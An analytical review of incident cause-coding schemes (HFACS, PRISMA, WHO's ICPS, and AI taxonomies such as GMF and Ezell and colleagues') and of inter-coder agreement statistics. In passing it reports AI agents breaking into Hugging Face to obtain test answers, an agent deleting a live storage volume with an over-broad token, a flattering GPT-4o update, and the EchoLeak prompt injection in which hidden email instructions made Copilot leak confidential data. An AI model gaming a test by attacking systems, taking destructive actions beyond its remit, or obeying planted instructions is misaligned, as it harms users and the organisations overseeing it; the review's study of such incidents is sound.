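The U.S. Department of Defense's *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (DoD HFACS) version 8.0* (2022) has investigators first reconstruct the sequence of events, ask why each abnormal event happened, and work out how the causes relate to each other. They assign codes only after this analysis, and they must write a statement of the evidence for each code. According to the manual, if the statement is hard to write, the code probably doesn't apply or the evidence needs another look.

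Smits, Janssen and colleagues (2009), in *Analysis of unintended events in hospitals*, had analysts repeat earlier analyses of 300 reports. The analysts agreed more on how to sort causes (a kappa of 0.63 to 0.71) than on how many causes an event had (0.46). A trial in which coders only sort causes already identified for them will therefore probably overstate the reliability of cause coding.

### From the act back to the organisation

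Smits and colleagues tested PRISMA, a method for analysing hospital events, and the Eindhoven Classification Model, the taxonomy that goes with it. In PRISMA, the analyst writes the event at the top of a page, puts its direct causes underneath, and keeps asking why each of those happened. The result is a causal tree, and the last cause on each branch is a "root cause". Suppose a heart monitor fails during an emergency because its battery is flat. A nurse had not plugged the monitor in, and the battery ran down quickly because managers had put off replacing old equipment. The tree has two root causes, one human and one organisational.

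The analyst then sorts the root causes into 20 subcategories. Technical causes include poor design and defective materials. Organisational causes include bad protocols, a safety culture that tolerates risk, and management decisions that put output ahead of safety. The analyst divides human causes by whether the person was solving an unfamiliar problem, applying rules or using a practised skill. Other categories cover patient-related factors and anything unclassifiable.

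In *The nature and causes of unintended events reported at ten emergency departments*, Smits, Groenewegen and colleagues (2009) applied this to 522 events in Dutch hospitals. A researcher interviewed the person who reported each event, usually within a few days. Of the 845 root causes, 60% were human, 25% organisational and 11% technical. Half the events had only one root cause.

The rules of the analysis partly explain that result. The researcher left out reporters' own theories about organisational or technical causes, and did not count a missing safeguard as a cause. For example, if two members of staff ordered the same blood test for one patient, the lack of an automatic warning did not count, even though a warning would have prevented the duplicate. Both rules keep speculation out of the data, but they also reduce the number of organisational and technical causes recorded.

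Across these groups, 46% of the root causes were "external", meaning they came from outside the emergency department. Nobody interviewed staff in other departments, so the study could record that a surgeon forgot to hand over a beeper, but not any explanation the surgeon might have given. Smits and colleagues also point out that people find it easier to report other departments' mistakes than their own.

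Other studies using the Eindhoven model have found different patterns. *Long length of stay at the emergency department* examined patients who had waited more than six hours and found mostly organisational causes. *Delayed Recognition of Deterioration of Patients in General Wards* examined unplanned admissions to intensive care and found mostly human monitoring failures. The share of human causes depends heavily on which events the analysts examine, and probably also on what evidence they have and when they stop looking for further causes.

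HFACS has four levels, from the unsafe act to the organisation, and uses a fixed series of questions instead of a tree. In the 2022 military version, investigators ask what the person did, and whether it was an error or a known deviation from the rules. They then ask about the person's mental and physical state, surroundings, teamwork and training, before moving on to supervisors and the organisation. Some codes require further checks. For instance, an investigator who chooses "untrained operator" must also consider whether supervisors or the training programme were at fault.

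The manual also requires at least one precondition for every unsafe act. This stops investigators from blaming the pilot and looking no further. It also means that every accident with an unsafe act will have a precondition recorded, so an analyst shouldn't treat the frequency of preconditions as a finding.

### The PocketOS deletion in HFACS terms

The table applies HFACS's questions to the PocketOS incident, using only public information. The answers are an interpretation, since HFACS was designed to classify human error.

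| Level | Question | Answer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe act | What did the agent do? | Sent a delete command for a live storage volume | Known from Railway's account |
| Unsafe act | Was it an error or a known deviation? | Depends on the agent's instructions and how it processed them | Unknown |
| Precondition | What made the act possible? | A token for the whole account was within the agent's reach | Known |
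| Supervision | Should someone have restricted the agent or approved the command? | Depends on how PocketOS had set up the agent | Unknown |
| Organisation | What decisions lay behind these conditions? | Railway's tokens had broad access, and its interface deleted data at once | Design known, reasons unknown |

The questions are useful even where the answers are missing, because they show whom to ask. They also help identify causes outside the AI. The first row alone would suggest a better model as the remedy, while the third and fifth rows suggest tokens with narrower permissions and a delay before deletion.

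HFACS fits less well in other respects. Its codes for fatigue and low oxygen are irrelevant, and its distinction between an error and a known deviation depends on the operator having intentions. The larger problem is that HFACS was designed for a single chain of command, and this incident involved four companies. The military version classes outsiders' actions as part of the physical environment, under the same code as animals. Railway was an outsider to PocketOS, but it made the most useful change after the incident.

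The missing undo is also hard to classify. It did not lead the agent to send the command, but it made the consequences worse. The U.S. Department of Defense tells investigators to include factors that affected only the severity of an accident. Under the rule in the Dutch emergency department study, a safeguard that did not exist would not count as a cause. An analyst could reply that the programming interface's lack of an undo was a design failure, because Railway's dashboard already had one. Two careful coders could therefore disagree about whether the missing undo, which Railway later fixed, was a cause.

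### Do the categories end the inquiry too early?

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and the best-known critic of error taxonomies, begins *Punishing People or Learning from Failure?* with a 1947 study by Paul Fitts and his colleague Jones. They found that military pilots kept confusing the flap handle with the landing gear handle because the two looked and felt alike and were in the same place. Fitts and Jones treated "pilot error" as a reason to examine the cockpit, but Dekker argues that taxonomies such as HFACS encourage investigators to accept it as the explanation for an accident.

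On this view, labels like "complacency" and "loss of situation awareness" are judgements made in hindsight. Saying that a pilot lost situation awareness means only that the pilot failed to notice something that later turned out to matter. Dekker thinks that adding levels doesn't help, because "failure to provide oversight" is the same sort of judgement about a supervisor. It moves the blame up the hierarchy without explaining why the supervisor's choices seemed reasonable at the time.

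Dekker's example is ValuJet Flight 592, which crashed after oxygen generators caught fire in its cargo hold, killing 110 people. Mechanics had not fitted safety caps to the generators. Their work card told them to fit caps to any generator that had not been "expended", but the ones they were removing were labelled "expired", which meant something else. No caps were available in Miami either. The HFACS code "procedure or checklist not followed correctly" would be accurate, but it would omit the confusing wording and the lack of caps, which a manager would need to know about to prevent a repeat.

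HFACS has other codes that could help here, including one for unclear written guidance, and its questions cover a lack of resources. A thorough investigator could record both problems. Dekker's concern is with investigators who stop at the first code that fits.

Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) make a broader version of the objection in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*. They compared eight accident investigation manuals and concluded that the causes investigators find reflect the manual's assumptions about how accidents happen. Those causes then tend to become the things to fix. In *Doctors Are More Dangerous Than Gun Owners*, Dekker extended the criticism to statistics, arguing that counting errors gives people an illusion of control.

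Hopkins defends James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, on which HFACS is based. Investigators who follow the model have to look for the causes of human error, so if a pilot misread a dial, they would ask whether the dial was badly lit. The model also covers accidents in which the people at the controls made no error. Hopkins's example is the two space shuttle disasters, which resulted from management decisions made before launch. Hopkins accepts that it is unfair to use hindsight to assign blame, but considers hindsight an advantage for prevention, because it lets investigators see things that nobody involved could see.

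Hopkins's argument defends Reason's model well, but it is a weaker defence of the codes. He was replying to a later book by Dekker, and an investigator who accepts the model can still record "complacency" as a cause.

There is little direct evidence for either side. Dekker argues mainly from individual accidents, and Lundberg and colleagues studied manuals rather than watching investigators use them. Results from the Dutch emergency departments offer some support for Dekker, since analysts used a method designed to reveal problems in the system and still found a single cause for half the events. But the study of long waits used an extended version of the same taxonomy and found mostly organisational causes, so the categories don't force investigators to find human causes. A better test would be to give the same accidents to two similar groups of investigators, one with a list of codes and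 one without, and compare what they found.

Until someone does that, the military's approach of using broad questions to look for causes and codes only to file them seems reasonable. *Unplanned return presentations of older patients to the emergency department* describes an even more cautious procedure, in which two researchers independently built a causal tree for each case, then settled on a final version with a third researcher before anyone chose a code.

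The problem takes a different form in AI databases, because an editor working from a news story usually has no investigation that a label could cut short. Readers may see a cause code and wrongly assume that the incident was investigated.

### The AI cause taxonomies

MIT's causal taxonomy is the simplest. Its codes for entity, intent and timing are quick to assign and useful for searching. But the entity code, which was "AI" for the PocketOS incident, records little more than who acted last, so it has the same weakness as "pilot error".

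Intent can be ambiguous too. In the Hugging Face breach, the agents broke in while trying to get the test answers, but OpenAI had not intended them to attack anyone. The right code depends on whose intent the coder considers.

Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) covers the technology in more detail. Pittaras and McGregor designed it for incidents where outsiders seldom know the cause (*A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, 2023). Annotators first identify the system's purpose, which is nearly always clear. They then infer how it was built, and finally what technical fault led to the harm. At each stage they can consult similar incidents in the AIID and draw on expert knowledge.

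One example is the arrest of a Palestinian who had posted "good morning" in Arabic, which Facebook's software translated as "attack them". The system's goal was translation, and its method could be identified from news reports that Facebook had moved to neural networks. To find the likely fault, an annotator could look at other translation failures and at what researchers know about languages with little training data. That evidence led to the labels "distributional bias" and "limited training data".

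Annotators link each label to a passage in the reports, explain their reasoning, and mark the label "known" if they are nearly certain or "potential" if they think it likely but are less sure. In the first 41 incidents, 51% of the labels were "potential". That figure includes labels for goals, which are easier to identify than methods and faults. If all the goal labels were "known", the published averages imply that only about 39% of the labels for methods and faults were "known".

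Showing this uncertainty is a strength of GMF, but its use of earlier incidents is riskier. If one annotator guesses that a translation failure came from biased data, the next may treat the guess as a precedent, and eventually the database will seem to show that biased data causes most translation failures. Someone who rereads the written reasons should be able to detect this.

GMF also covers only technical faults. Pittaras and McGregor planned to add other perspectives, because incidents often have organisational causes and remedies.

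The framework closest to HFACS is by Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. It sorts causes into three groups:

- System factors are the same wherever the agent is used. They include training data, training methods, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects a model to its tools.
- Contextual factors belong to the particular task. They include unclear requests, misleading web pages and tools with more access than the task needs.
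- Cognitive errors are failures to notice something, understand it, choose a sensible action or carry the action out properly. Ezell and colleagues use the term for visible flaws in behaviour, without assuming that an agent thinks like a person.

Cognitive errors come last in the causal chain, and the other two groups help explain them. PocketOS's token would be a contextual factor, in the category of excessive tool access. Sending the command looks like a failure of decision-making, but it could equally have begun with a failure to understand which volume the command would delete.

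Investigators need logs to choose between those possibilities. Ezell and colleagues want developers and the companies that deploy agents to keep a complete record of each component's inputs and outputs, including prompts, web pages, tool responses, actions and the model's written reasoning. Investigators would also need the exact model version, a history of changes to the system, and the tool's permissions and its state before and after the event. Incident reports could contain redacted extracts, with the full logs available on request.

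Companies may not keep those logs for long. In 2025, Anthropic kept them for 30 days by default, or up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies, and it had agreements with some customers to store nothing by default. An investigator who asked for the logs two months after an incident might find them deleted. Even a complete log may not show the cause, because a model's written reasoning can differ from the process that produced its behaviour.

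EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows that outsiders may be able to identify only some of the causes of a failure. Researchers found that hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal confidential data. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could tell that the filters had failed and that the email was the trigger, but not whether the model had mistaken the instructions for a genuine request or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. Those two failures would probably need different fixes.

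Developers also have trouble identifying the causes of incidents in their own systems. When an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, OpenAI had all the records but could only suggest that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, might have combined to cause it.

### What an outsider can honestly code

The table gives a judgement of how well an editor could answer each question from news reports alone.

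| Taxonomy | Question | Can an outsider answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | Timing | Usually |
| MIT | Intent | Often, if the coder states whose intent |
| MIT | Entity | Yes, but only as the last actor |
| GMF | Goal | Nearly always |
| GMF | Method | Often, at a general level |
| GMF | Technical fault | Mostly as "potential" |
| Ezell and colleagues | Contextual factors | If someone involved publishes the details |
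| Ezell and colleagues | Cognitive errors | The behaviour, but rarely which step failed |
| Ezell and colleagues | System factors | Rarely, unless the developer explains |

Developers sometimes explain what caused an incident. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said someone had changed the system prompt to direct a specific response on a political topic. An outsider can reasonably code the system prompt as the cause and name xAI as the source. Naming the source matters because a company has an interest in which cause the public hears about.

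GMF's two labels are a good start, but "potential" covers both a strong inference from a technical account and a guess based on similar cases. A separate field for the kind of evidence would distinguish them. A database could also separate direct causes from contributing factors, as the OECD's form does, according to Sidhu and colleagues.

Analysts who count only the "known" causes will overcount model misbehavior and undercount badly designed permissions, because the last act before an accident is usually the easiest thing to establish. They should report these counts alongside the number of incidents whose cause outsiders could not determine.

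## Whether two coders give the same report the same codes

An analyst can rely on counts of cause codes only if different coders would give the same report the same codes. Suppose one coder files the PocketOS deletion under "excessive tool access" and another files it under "poor decision by the agent". Both choices are defensible. If different people code each year's reports, a rise in "excessive tool access" may only reflect a change of coders. Anyone searching under that code will also miss similar cases that the other coder filed elsewhere.

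Researchers test whether coders agree by having several people code the same reports separately. The agreement scores depend heavily on the formula and on what the coders have to do. This is largely why supporters and critics of HFACS have cited the same experiments to support opposite conclusions.

### Four measures of agreement

Raw agreement is the share of decisions on which coders match. Suppose two coders each pick ten of the 147 detailed codes in the military version of HFACS to describe an accident, and five of their picks are the same. They agree about those five and about the 132 codes that neither of them picked, so raw agreement is 137 out of 147, or 93%. The figure is this high only because the list is long. Most of the agreement is about codes that neither coder would seriously have considered, such as a code for bad weather when the accident happened on a clear day.

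Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the raw agreement, and $P_e$ is the agreement expected if each coder picked ten codes at random. Both would pick any given code about 0.5% of the time and both would leave it out about 86.9% of the time, so $P_e$ is roughly 0.873. Kappa is then (0.932 − 0.873) / (1 − 0.873), or about 0.46. This is Cohen's kappa, which is for two coders. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups.

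Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the share of decisions on which the coders differ, here 10 out of 147, or 0.0680. $D_e$ is the share we would expect if we pooled all the coders' answers and reassigned them at random, which is 0.1272. Alpha is about 0.47, almost the same as kappa. Alpha's advantage is that it works with any number of coders, even when some of them skip reports.

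The within-group index, $r_{wg}$, scores one code at a time:

$$r_{wg} = 1 - \frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}$$

$s^2$ is the variance of the coders' answers, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance that random answers would have. For yes-or-no answers, "random" means a coin toss, and with a large group the formula reduces to $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of coders who picked the code. The index is 1 if everybody or nobody picks the code, and 0 if exactly half do. A code that one coder in 20 picks scores 0.81, the same as a code that 19 in 20 pick.

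| Measure | Score for the two coders |
|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.93 |
| $r_{wg}$, averaged over all 147 codes | 0.93 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.47 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.46 |
| Shared codes as a proportion of the 15 that either coder picked | 0.33 |

The proportion in the last row, the Jaccard index, ignores codes that neither coder picked. It is the simplest guide to whether the two coders found the same causes. In this example they mostly didn't. When one coder picked a code, the other picked it only half the time.

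Kappa can also mislead, particularly with rare categories. If two coders each flag two reports out of 100 as involving a child, but flag different ones, raw agreement is 96% and kappa is slightly below zero. If they had flagged one report in common, kappa would have been 0.49. A test with only a few examples of a category therefore provides very little information about it.

There is no standard threshold for acceptable agreement between coders. *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (Ergai, 2013) lists the usual rules of thumb. Krippendorff considers data reliable if alpha is at least 0.8, and would draw only tentative conclusions if it is between 0.667 and 0.8. One popular scale for kappa labels 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", while another labels 0.40 to 0.75 "good". A kappa of 0.5 could therefore be moderate, good or too low to use, depending on the scale.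 It makes more sense to set the threshold based on how the codes will be used. Reporting that a cause has become 10% more common requires much better agreement than searching for similar incidents, where the user can discard a few wrong results.

### Finding causes and coding them in one step

O'Connor used $r_{wg}$ to measure agreement among the naval aviators who tested the military version of HFACS, each of whom coded one of two real accidents. At least half the aviators picked only seven of the codes for the aeroplane accident and ten for the helicopter accident. None of these 17 codes reached an $r_{wg}$ of 0.6, which O'Connor took as a sign of substantial agreement. Of the codes that most aviators rejected, 72% reached 0.6 for the aeroplane accident and 88% for the helicopter accident.

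Part of this contrast comes from the formula. A code that most people pick reaches 0.6 only if about 89% of them pick it. In the helicopter accident, 88% of trainees blamed inadequate command oversight, which many people would call good agreement, but the score was 0.56. A code that only a few people pick passes easily. $r_{wg}$ had no established threshold, so O'Connor borrowed one from kappa, where 0.6 means something different. Many of the rejections were also easy, because a coder can dismiss 35 codes at once if weather, equipment and medical problems clearly played no part.

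The trainees still disagreed about important things. Half recorded that the aeroplane's crew had ignored a warning, and half did not. They also missed much of what the two experts found. They beat chance on only about a third of the experts' 47 codes, and a clear majority left out another 17. For instance, the experts thought someone in the aeroplane crew's chain of command had ordered a violation, but only 10% of trainees recorded this. Trainees did better on the codes that the experts rejected, beating chance on 98% of them for one accident and 99% for the other.

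"Chance" in this comparison also seems to mean a coin toss, because a code that 45% of trainees picked counted as no better than chance. Someone picking ten codes at random would choose any particular one only 7% of the time, and by that standard the trainees did better than "about a third" suggests. That still wouldn't reassure an analyst if more than half the coders had left out something that contributed to a crash.

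O'Connor blamed overlapping codes for much of the disagreement. The definition of "complacency", for example, mentions "an attitude of overconfidence", and "overconfidence" is a separate code. In the helicopter accident, 80% of trainees picked complacency and 86% picked overconfidence, so most must have picked both. Even when coders agree, overlap can make a count of causes include one attitude twice. O'Connor thought the scheme could lose at least a third of its codes.

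A real accident board is a team with far more evidence than a written summary, so the experiment may have understated the scheme's reliability. In *Evaluation of a Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, O'Connor and Walker (2011) divided 204 students into 30 simulated boards and gave each board the evidence from one of two accidents. The results were much the same. Average agreement between boards was at least 50% for 91.0% of the codes they left out, but for only 14.6% of the codes they selected. Discussion within a board can correct one person's slip, but it doesn't stop different boards from choosing different codes when the codes overlap.

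### Sorting causes that someone else has found

Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016), in a journal paper with the same title as Ergai's dissertation, asked coders to classify causes that had already been identified. They recruited 125 safety professionals from two-day HFACS workshops and gave them 95 causes from real accident reports, five for each of the 19 original categories. One described a captain who chose to keep fishing despite a forecast of severe weather.

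Agreement between coders was acceptable overall, and coders agreed slightly more with their own earlier answers when they repeated the task two weeks later. The detailed results in Ergai's dissertation are more mixed. Agreement fell below the minimum threshold for five of the 19 categories: skill-based errors, decision errors, inadequate supervision, planned inappropriate operations and supervisory violations. Three of the four supervision categories are on that list, which is a serious weakness in a scheme meant for identifying causes beyond the pilot.

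The items were also cleaner than real reports. Ergai tested them on ten graduate students, revised statements that too many students got wrong or found ambiguous, and split up statements that combined several causes. This is reasonable preparation for testing whether the category definitions make sense, but it removes many of the awkward cases on which coders would normally disagree. The results are therefore probably close to the best HFACS can achieve.

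Olsen (2011), in *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS*, found much lower agreement on a similar task. Air traffic controllers and human factors specialists trained themselves with a workbook and then coded the findings in 14 incident reports. Ergai reports that there were only four controllers and three specialists, and that the researcher had identified the causes for them beforehand. Agreement on the category was 36% among the controllers and 35% among the specialists. Agreement on which of the four levels a cause belonged to was 65% among the controllers and 56% among the specialists.

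| Test | Coders | Training | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Connor | 123 individuals | Two hours of practice | Find causes in a summary and choose from 147 codes | None of the 17 codes that at least half picked reached the threshold |
| O'Connor and Walker | 30 groups | Students on the safety officer course | Find causes in a body of evidence and choose from the detailed codes | At least 50% agreement on 14.6% of selected codes |
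| Olsen | 7 individuals | Self-paced workbook | Sort causes from 14 reports into HFACS categories | 35–36% agreement |
| Ergai and colleagues | 125 individuals | Two-day workshop | Sort 95 prepared statements into 19 categories | Acceptable overall, with five categories below the threshold |

Coders evidently can disagree even when the causes have already been identified for them. The workshop or the simplified statements may have helped Ergai's coders. Olsen's group was too small to settle the matter, but the specialists in it did no better than the controllers. People who know a lot about human error don't necessarily know how a particular scheme separates its categories.

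An earlier Australian experiment, also summarised by Ergai, found that the same person can code a report differently the second time. Four people used a local version of HFACS to code five air traffic reports, then coded them again four to 20 months later. They matched their own earlier categories only 36% to 46% of the time. Ergai's coders waited only two weeks, so some may have remembered their previous answers.

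### The dispute between Burnham and Shappell

These experiments led to a public argument. In *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell (2015) reviewed 14 papers with data on the reliability of HFACS and concluded that most had reported acceptable levels. Reliability was higher when coders had more training and when organisations had changed the original framework less. Two of the reviewers, Wiegmann and Shappell, had created HFACS.

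Burnham (2017), of the US Air Force Safety Center, objected in a letter to the journal that the review had misrepresented three of the papers, including both of O'Connor's experiments described above. The review listed all three as finding HFACS reliable because of their overall scores, although the researchers had said that these scores came from agreement about codes that clearly did not apply. Burnham added that only six of the 14 papers had specifically tested agreement between coders. By his count, five of those had found HFACS unreliable, and the sixth had used only two coders. The Air Force had already stopped coding Class C and D ground mishaps, its less serious accidents on the ground, from 1 October 2015 because it considered the military version of HFACS unreliable.

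Shappell replied that the detailed military codes "are not HFACS". Organisations add such codes to suit their own work, and the review had tried to separate them from the four levels and 19 categories of the original. He listed other reasons for low scores, including untrained coders, small numbers of accidents and tasks that required people to find causes before classifying them. He thought the military should have cut the 147 codes before giving up on the framework.

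Both sides have cited a 2010 experiment with 22 military officers. Ergai reports an average kappa of 0.76 across the broad categories. Burnham counts the experiment as evidence against HFACS because the officers did not agree well on the causes they selected. Both descriptions can be accurate, just as the two imaginary coders agreed on 93% of their decisions but only a third of the causes.

The two-step task can produce a similar gap. Suppose that two coders each independently notice 70% of the causes in a report, and that when both notice a cause, they put it in the same category 80% of the time. At least one of them will notice 91% of the causes, but both will notice only 49%. Their codes will match for about 43% of the causes that either of them noticed. If a researcher had given them a list of the causes, their codes would have matched for 80%. The Dutch hospital analysts in the previous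 section also agreed better on how to sort causes than on how many there were.

Task design therefore explains much of the dispute, but not Olsen's results. Shappell is right that O'Connor's experiments are poor evidence against the original 19 categories. He also points out that analysts typically use HFACS to group causes that investigators have already identified, which makes a sorting test appropriate. Many older tests were sorting tests. In the largest, according to Ergai, five coders classified more than 6,000 causes from general aviation accidents, with an average kappa of 0.72.

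But the Air Force had to decide whether to keep using its existing version, and Burnham looked at the right evidence for that decision. Shappell's suggestion to cut the number of codes seems better than not coding at all, provided someone tested the shorter list. O'Connor's design is usually more relevant to AI incidents, because a coder working from news stories has to find the causes as well as name them.

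### The Danish test of WHO's incident types

Denmark tested its version of WHO's patient safety framework, the ICPS, before using it nationally. In *Validating the Danish adaptation of the World Health Organization's International Classification* (2013), Mikkelsen, Thommesen and Andersen had 33 hospital safety managers code 58 reports of serious incidents, using 29 incident types. The managers received a short user guide and two worked examples but no other training, much as ordinary users would. They could assign each incident as many types as they thought applied.

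Mean kappa was 0.51, and kappa for individual cases ranged from 0.19 to 0.80. Each manager used an average of 2.5 types per case, but the group as a whole used almost nine. Agreement also varied widely between types.

| Incident type | Cases in which at least one coder used it | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Resources and organisation | 97% | 0.31 |
| Communication and documentation | 90% | 0.27 |
| Treatment, intervention or monitoring | 79% | 0.38 |
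| Medication | 26% | 0.83 |
| Other or unknown clinical process | 14% | 0.01 |
| Fall | 7% | 0.94 |

The most-used types had some of the worst agreement. This is partly because Mikkelsen and colleagues counted a type as used in a case if even one of the 33 coders picked it, so a vague type that attracts a few stray choices in every case will look both popular and unreliable. But "resources and organisation" clearly had a real problem. The researchers selected reports so that each type would have about two cases, yet at least one coder picked this type in 56 of the 58 reports. Almost any mishap in a hospital has something to do with its resources or organisation, so the label does little to distinguish one mishap from another.

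Coders also agreed poorly on the residual categories. They rarely used "other", which suggests that the list covered most events, but when one coder chose it, the rest hardly ever did. Because coders often disagree about whether an event fits an existing category, analysts should be careful about treating a growing "other" category as a sign of new kinds of incident.

Coders agreed more on longer reports. Each additional ten words was associated with a rise in agreement of about 1.2 percentage points, measured with a statistic that closely tracked kappa. One reporter wrote only that nobody had ordered a chest X-ray the patient should have had, and that the patient stayed in hospital longer as a result. Coders assigned this report 11 different types. Mikkelsen and colleagues thought only four were justified and suspected the others were guesses about what had happened. A fuller report about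 a 20-minute power cut, with its cause and suggested remedies, had a kappa of 0.80. A power cut is also easier to classify than a missing X-ray, so length may not explain all of the difference. Still, encouraging reporters to write a few more sentences takes little effort and helps anyone who later reads the narrative.

Managers who rated themselves as more experienced with Denmark's previous system did not agree any better. This fits Olsen's finding about specialists and suggests that schemes should train coders even when they are experts.

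Denmark used the results to revise the list. It split communication and resources into narrower subtypes, which should make those codes more useful for searching. Denmark would need a second test to learn whether the split also improved agreement, because narrower codes can be harder to choose between, as they were in the military version of HFACS.

### What testing the AI taxonomies have had

The main AI databases have published less about agreement between coders than the older schemes have. CSET designed its harm taxonomy partly to reduce differences between annotators. Paeth and colleagues report, without giving figures, that better definitions, examples and procedures reduced these differences but could not remove them, partly because annotators have different cultural and personal experience.

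*A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) describes how volunteers in AIAAIC's working group annotated real incidents separately, compared their answers, and revised the taxonomy week by week where they disagreed. This is a good way to find confusing definitions, but it can't show how well the finished taxonomy works for outsiders, because the annotators had spent months discussing what the categories meant.

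The best-documented test with human coders used a taxonomy of what companies, courts and regulators did after an incident. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026), two people separately labeled 300 records, choosing up to five of 32 subcategories for each, mainly to check a language model's labels. How closely the two people agreed depends on the measure. Kappa was 0.76, and raw agreement works out at about 95%. However, they shared only 66% of the labels that either had used, and they chose exactly the same set of labels for only 27% of the records.

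Agreement also varied between subcategories, with a kappa of just 0.17 for "conflict of interest protections". The annotators worked from a list of subcategory names and some general instructions. Popchanovska and colleagues had written rules for the boundaries most likely to cause trouble, such as when a fine counts as regulation rather than compensation, but left them out of the instructions. Including them might have improved agreement. On the other hand, the annotators saw a list of actions that a program had already extracted, so the test did not cover finding them in a news story.

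Cause codes seem harder to agree on. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, a study of AI incidents involving children, two coders reached an alpha of 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the failure behind it. They found it hardest to separate breaking the norms of a setting from breaking its formal rules, and improper use of a system from malicious use. Each incident could have only one primary failure, which was sometimes difficult to choose. In one case, a school's weapons detector mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. The published coding lists a reliability failure as primary and the lack of a human check as a contributing factor, but another coder could reasonably have reversed the two.

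The researchers rightly treat their findings about failures as provisional, but their main conclusion may be sounder than the alpha suggests. They found that harm to children occurred more often alongside problems of deployment, governance and misuse than alongside defects in the model. If coders confused improper use with malicious use, this finding would not change, because neither is a model defect. A study is therefore more useful if it publishes which categories coders confuse as well as how often they disagree.

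Some of the highest agreement scores come from sensible procedures that made agreement easy, because the coders either helped to design the study or had only a few categories to choose from. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), two of its authors classified 1,060 short summaries of harmful effects and reached an alpha of 0.97. For *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers sorted technical failures into four broad causes, after two people had refined the rules in a trial. A check on 31 incidents gave a kappa of 0.89.

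Very small samples are another problem. In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), the author and one experienced engineer agreed on all 20 incidents that they classified, for a kappa of 1.00, and the paper treats this as strong evidence that the taxonomy is unambiguous. But two coders who normally agreed 86% of the time would still agree on all 20 incidents in about one test in 20. The engineer also marked four of the 20 cases as ambiguous. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three authors used their taxonomy of AI security incidents to tag only five incidents, with agreement scores between 0.65 and 0.78. They disagreed most about harm, where two of them had much less background than the third, and concluded that coders needed guidelines.

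None of these scores is for the CSET, GMF or MIT taxonomies that the AI Incident Database hosts, so a researcher who uses those taxonomies' codes to report a trend can't cite these scores as evidence that another coder would have found the same trend.

### A test to pass before release

The older experiments suggest what a new AI schema should go through before an organisation starts publishing counts from it:

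1. Recruit at least ten coders from the groups that will do the work, none of whom helped to write the categories. Give them only the guide and training that future coders will receive.
2. Draw about 150 real reports at random and leave them as they are, including the short and confusing ones. Then add enough reports to give every rare category at least ten examples, and analyse these separately.
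3. Have everyone code the full reports alone. Afterwards, give them a list of causes and harms that someone else has extracted from a second set of reports, and have them sort those.
4. For each field and category, publish how often coders used it, its alpha or kappa, the share of labels in common, and the categories that coders most often confused with it.
5. Rewrite or merge the categories that fail, and repeat the test with new reports and some new coders.
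6. Have a few coders repeat part of the work several months later, to see whether they agree with themselves.

O'Connor recommended testing with many likely users because most earlier studies had relied on pairs of specially trained coders. With only two coders, one person's habits can decide the result. Small samples also make the result less precise. If two coders agree on 80% of reports, the margin of error is about six percentage points for a sample of 150 reports and about 18 points for a sample of 20. The extra reports for rare categories are necessary because a category that covers 2% of incidents would probably appear only about three times in a random sample of 150.

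Comparing the two tasks shows the designers what to fix. If coders do well with extracted causes but badly with full reports, the categories are probably fine and the coders need a better report form or better instructions on what to look for. If they do badly on both, the definitions overlap or the training is inadequate. The repeat test needs new reports, because otherwise a higher score may only mean that the coders remember the answers from discussing the difficult cases.

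Krippendorff's thresholds would be a reasonable starting point for deciding what to publish. A database could publish trends for categories with an alpha of at least 0.8, label trends for those between 0.667 and 0.8 as tentative, and use categories below 0.667 only for searching. It could also combine categories into broader groups. Olsen's coders agreed far more often on the level of a cause than on its category, so counts by level would have been more reliable. But Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether AI taxonomies can have clear boundaries and full coverage without becoming too coarse to be informative.

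Designers should also check how often coders answered "unknown". If every coder chooses it for the cause of every incident, raw agreement is perfect but the field is useless. Coders may be right to choose it often when the only sources are news stories, but a database with a high rate of unknown causes should not publish a chart of causes.

The Danish managers needed well over four hours to code 58 short reports. At that rate, a test with 150 reports would take each coder more than ten hours, and ten coders more than 100 hours in total. AI incident records would probably take longer because they often have several news articles attached. The test would still be little work compared with coding thousands of records using categories that turn out not to work.

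Coders who read the same misleading article can all make the same mistake, so good agreement would not prove that the codes are right. The organisers could check accuracy using incidents that were later investigated. For example, coders could classify the PocketOS deletion from the first press reports, and the organisers could compare their answers with codes based on Railway's technical account. If all ten coders blamed the model and none recorded the missing undo, they would agree perfectly but miss the problem that Railway went on to fix.

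## Using language models to classify reports

The Danish managers took well over four hours to code 58 reports. At that rate, one person would need more than 1,300 hours to code the 18,935 or so incidents and hazards in OECD AIM, and would have to start again whenever the categories changed. Mylius cites both problems as reasons to automate the MIT tracker. A language model can keep up with a growing number of reports, and it can apply new categories to old records, including records from databases that used different schemes.

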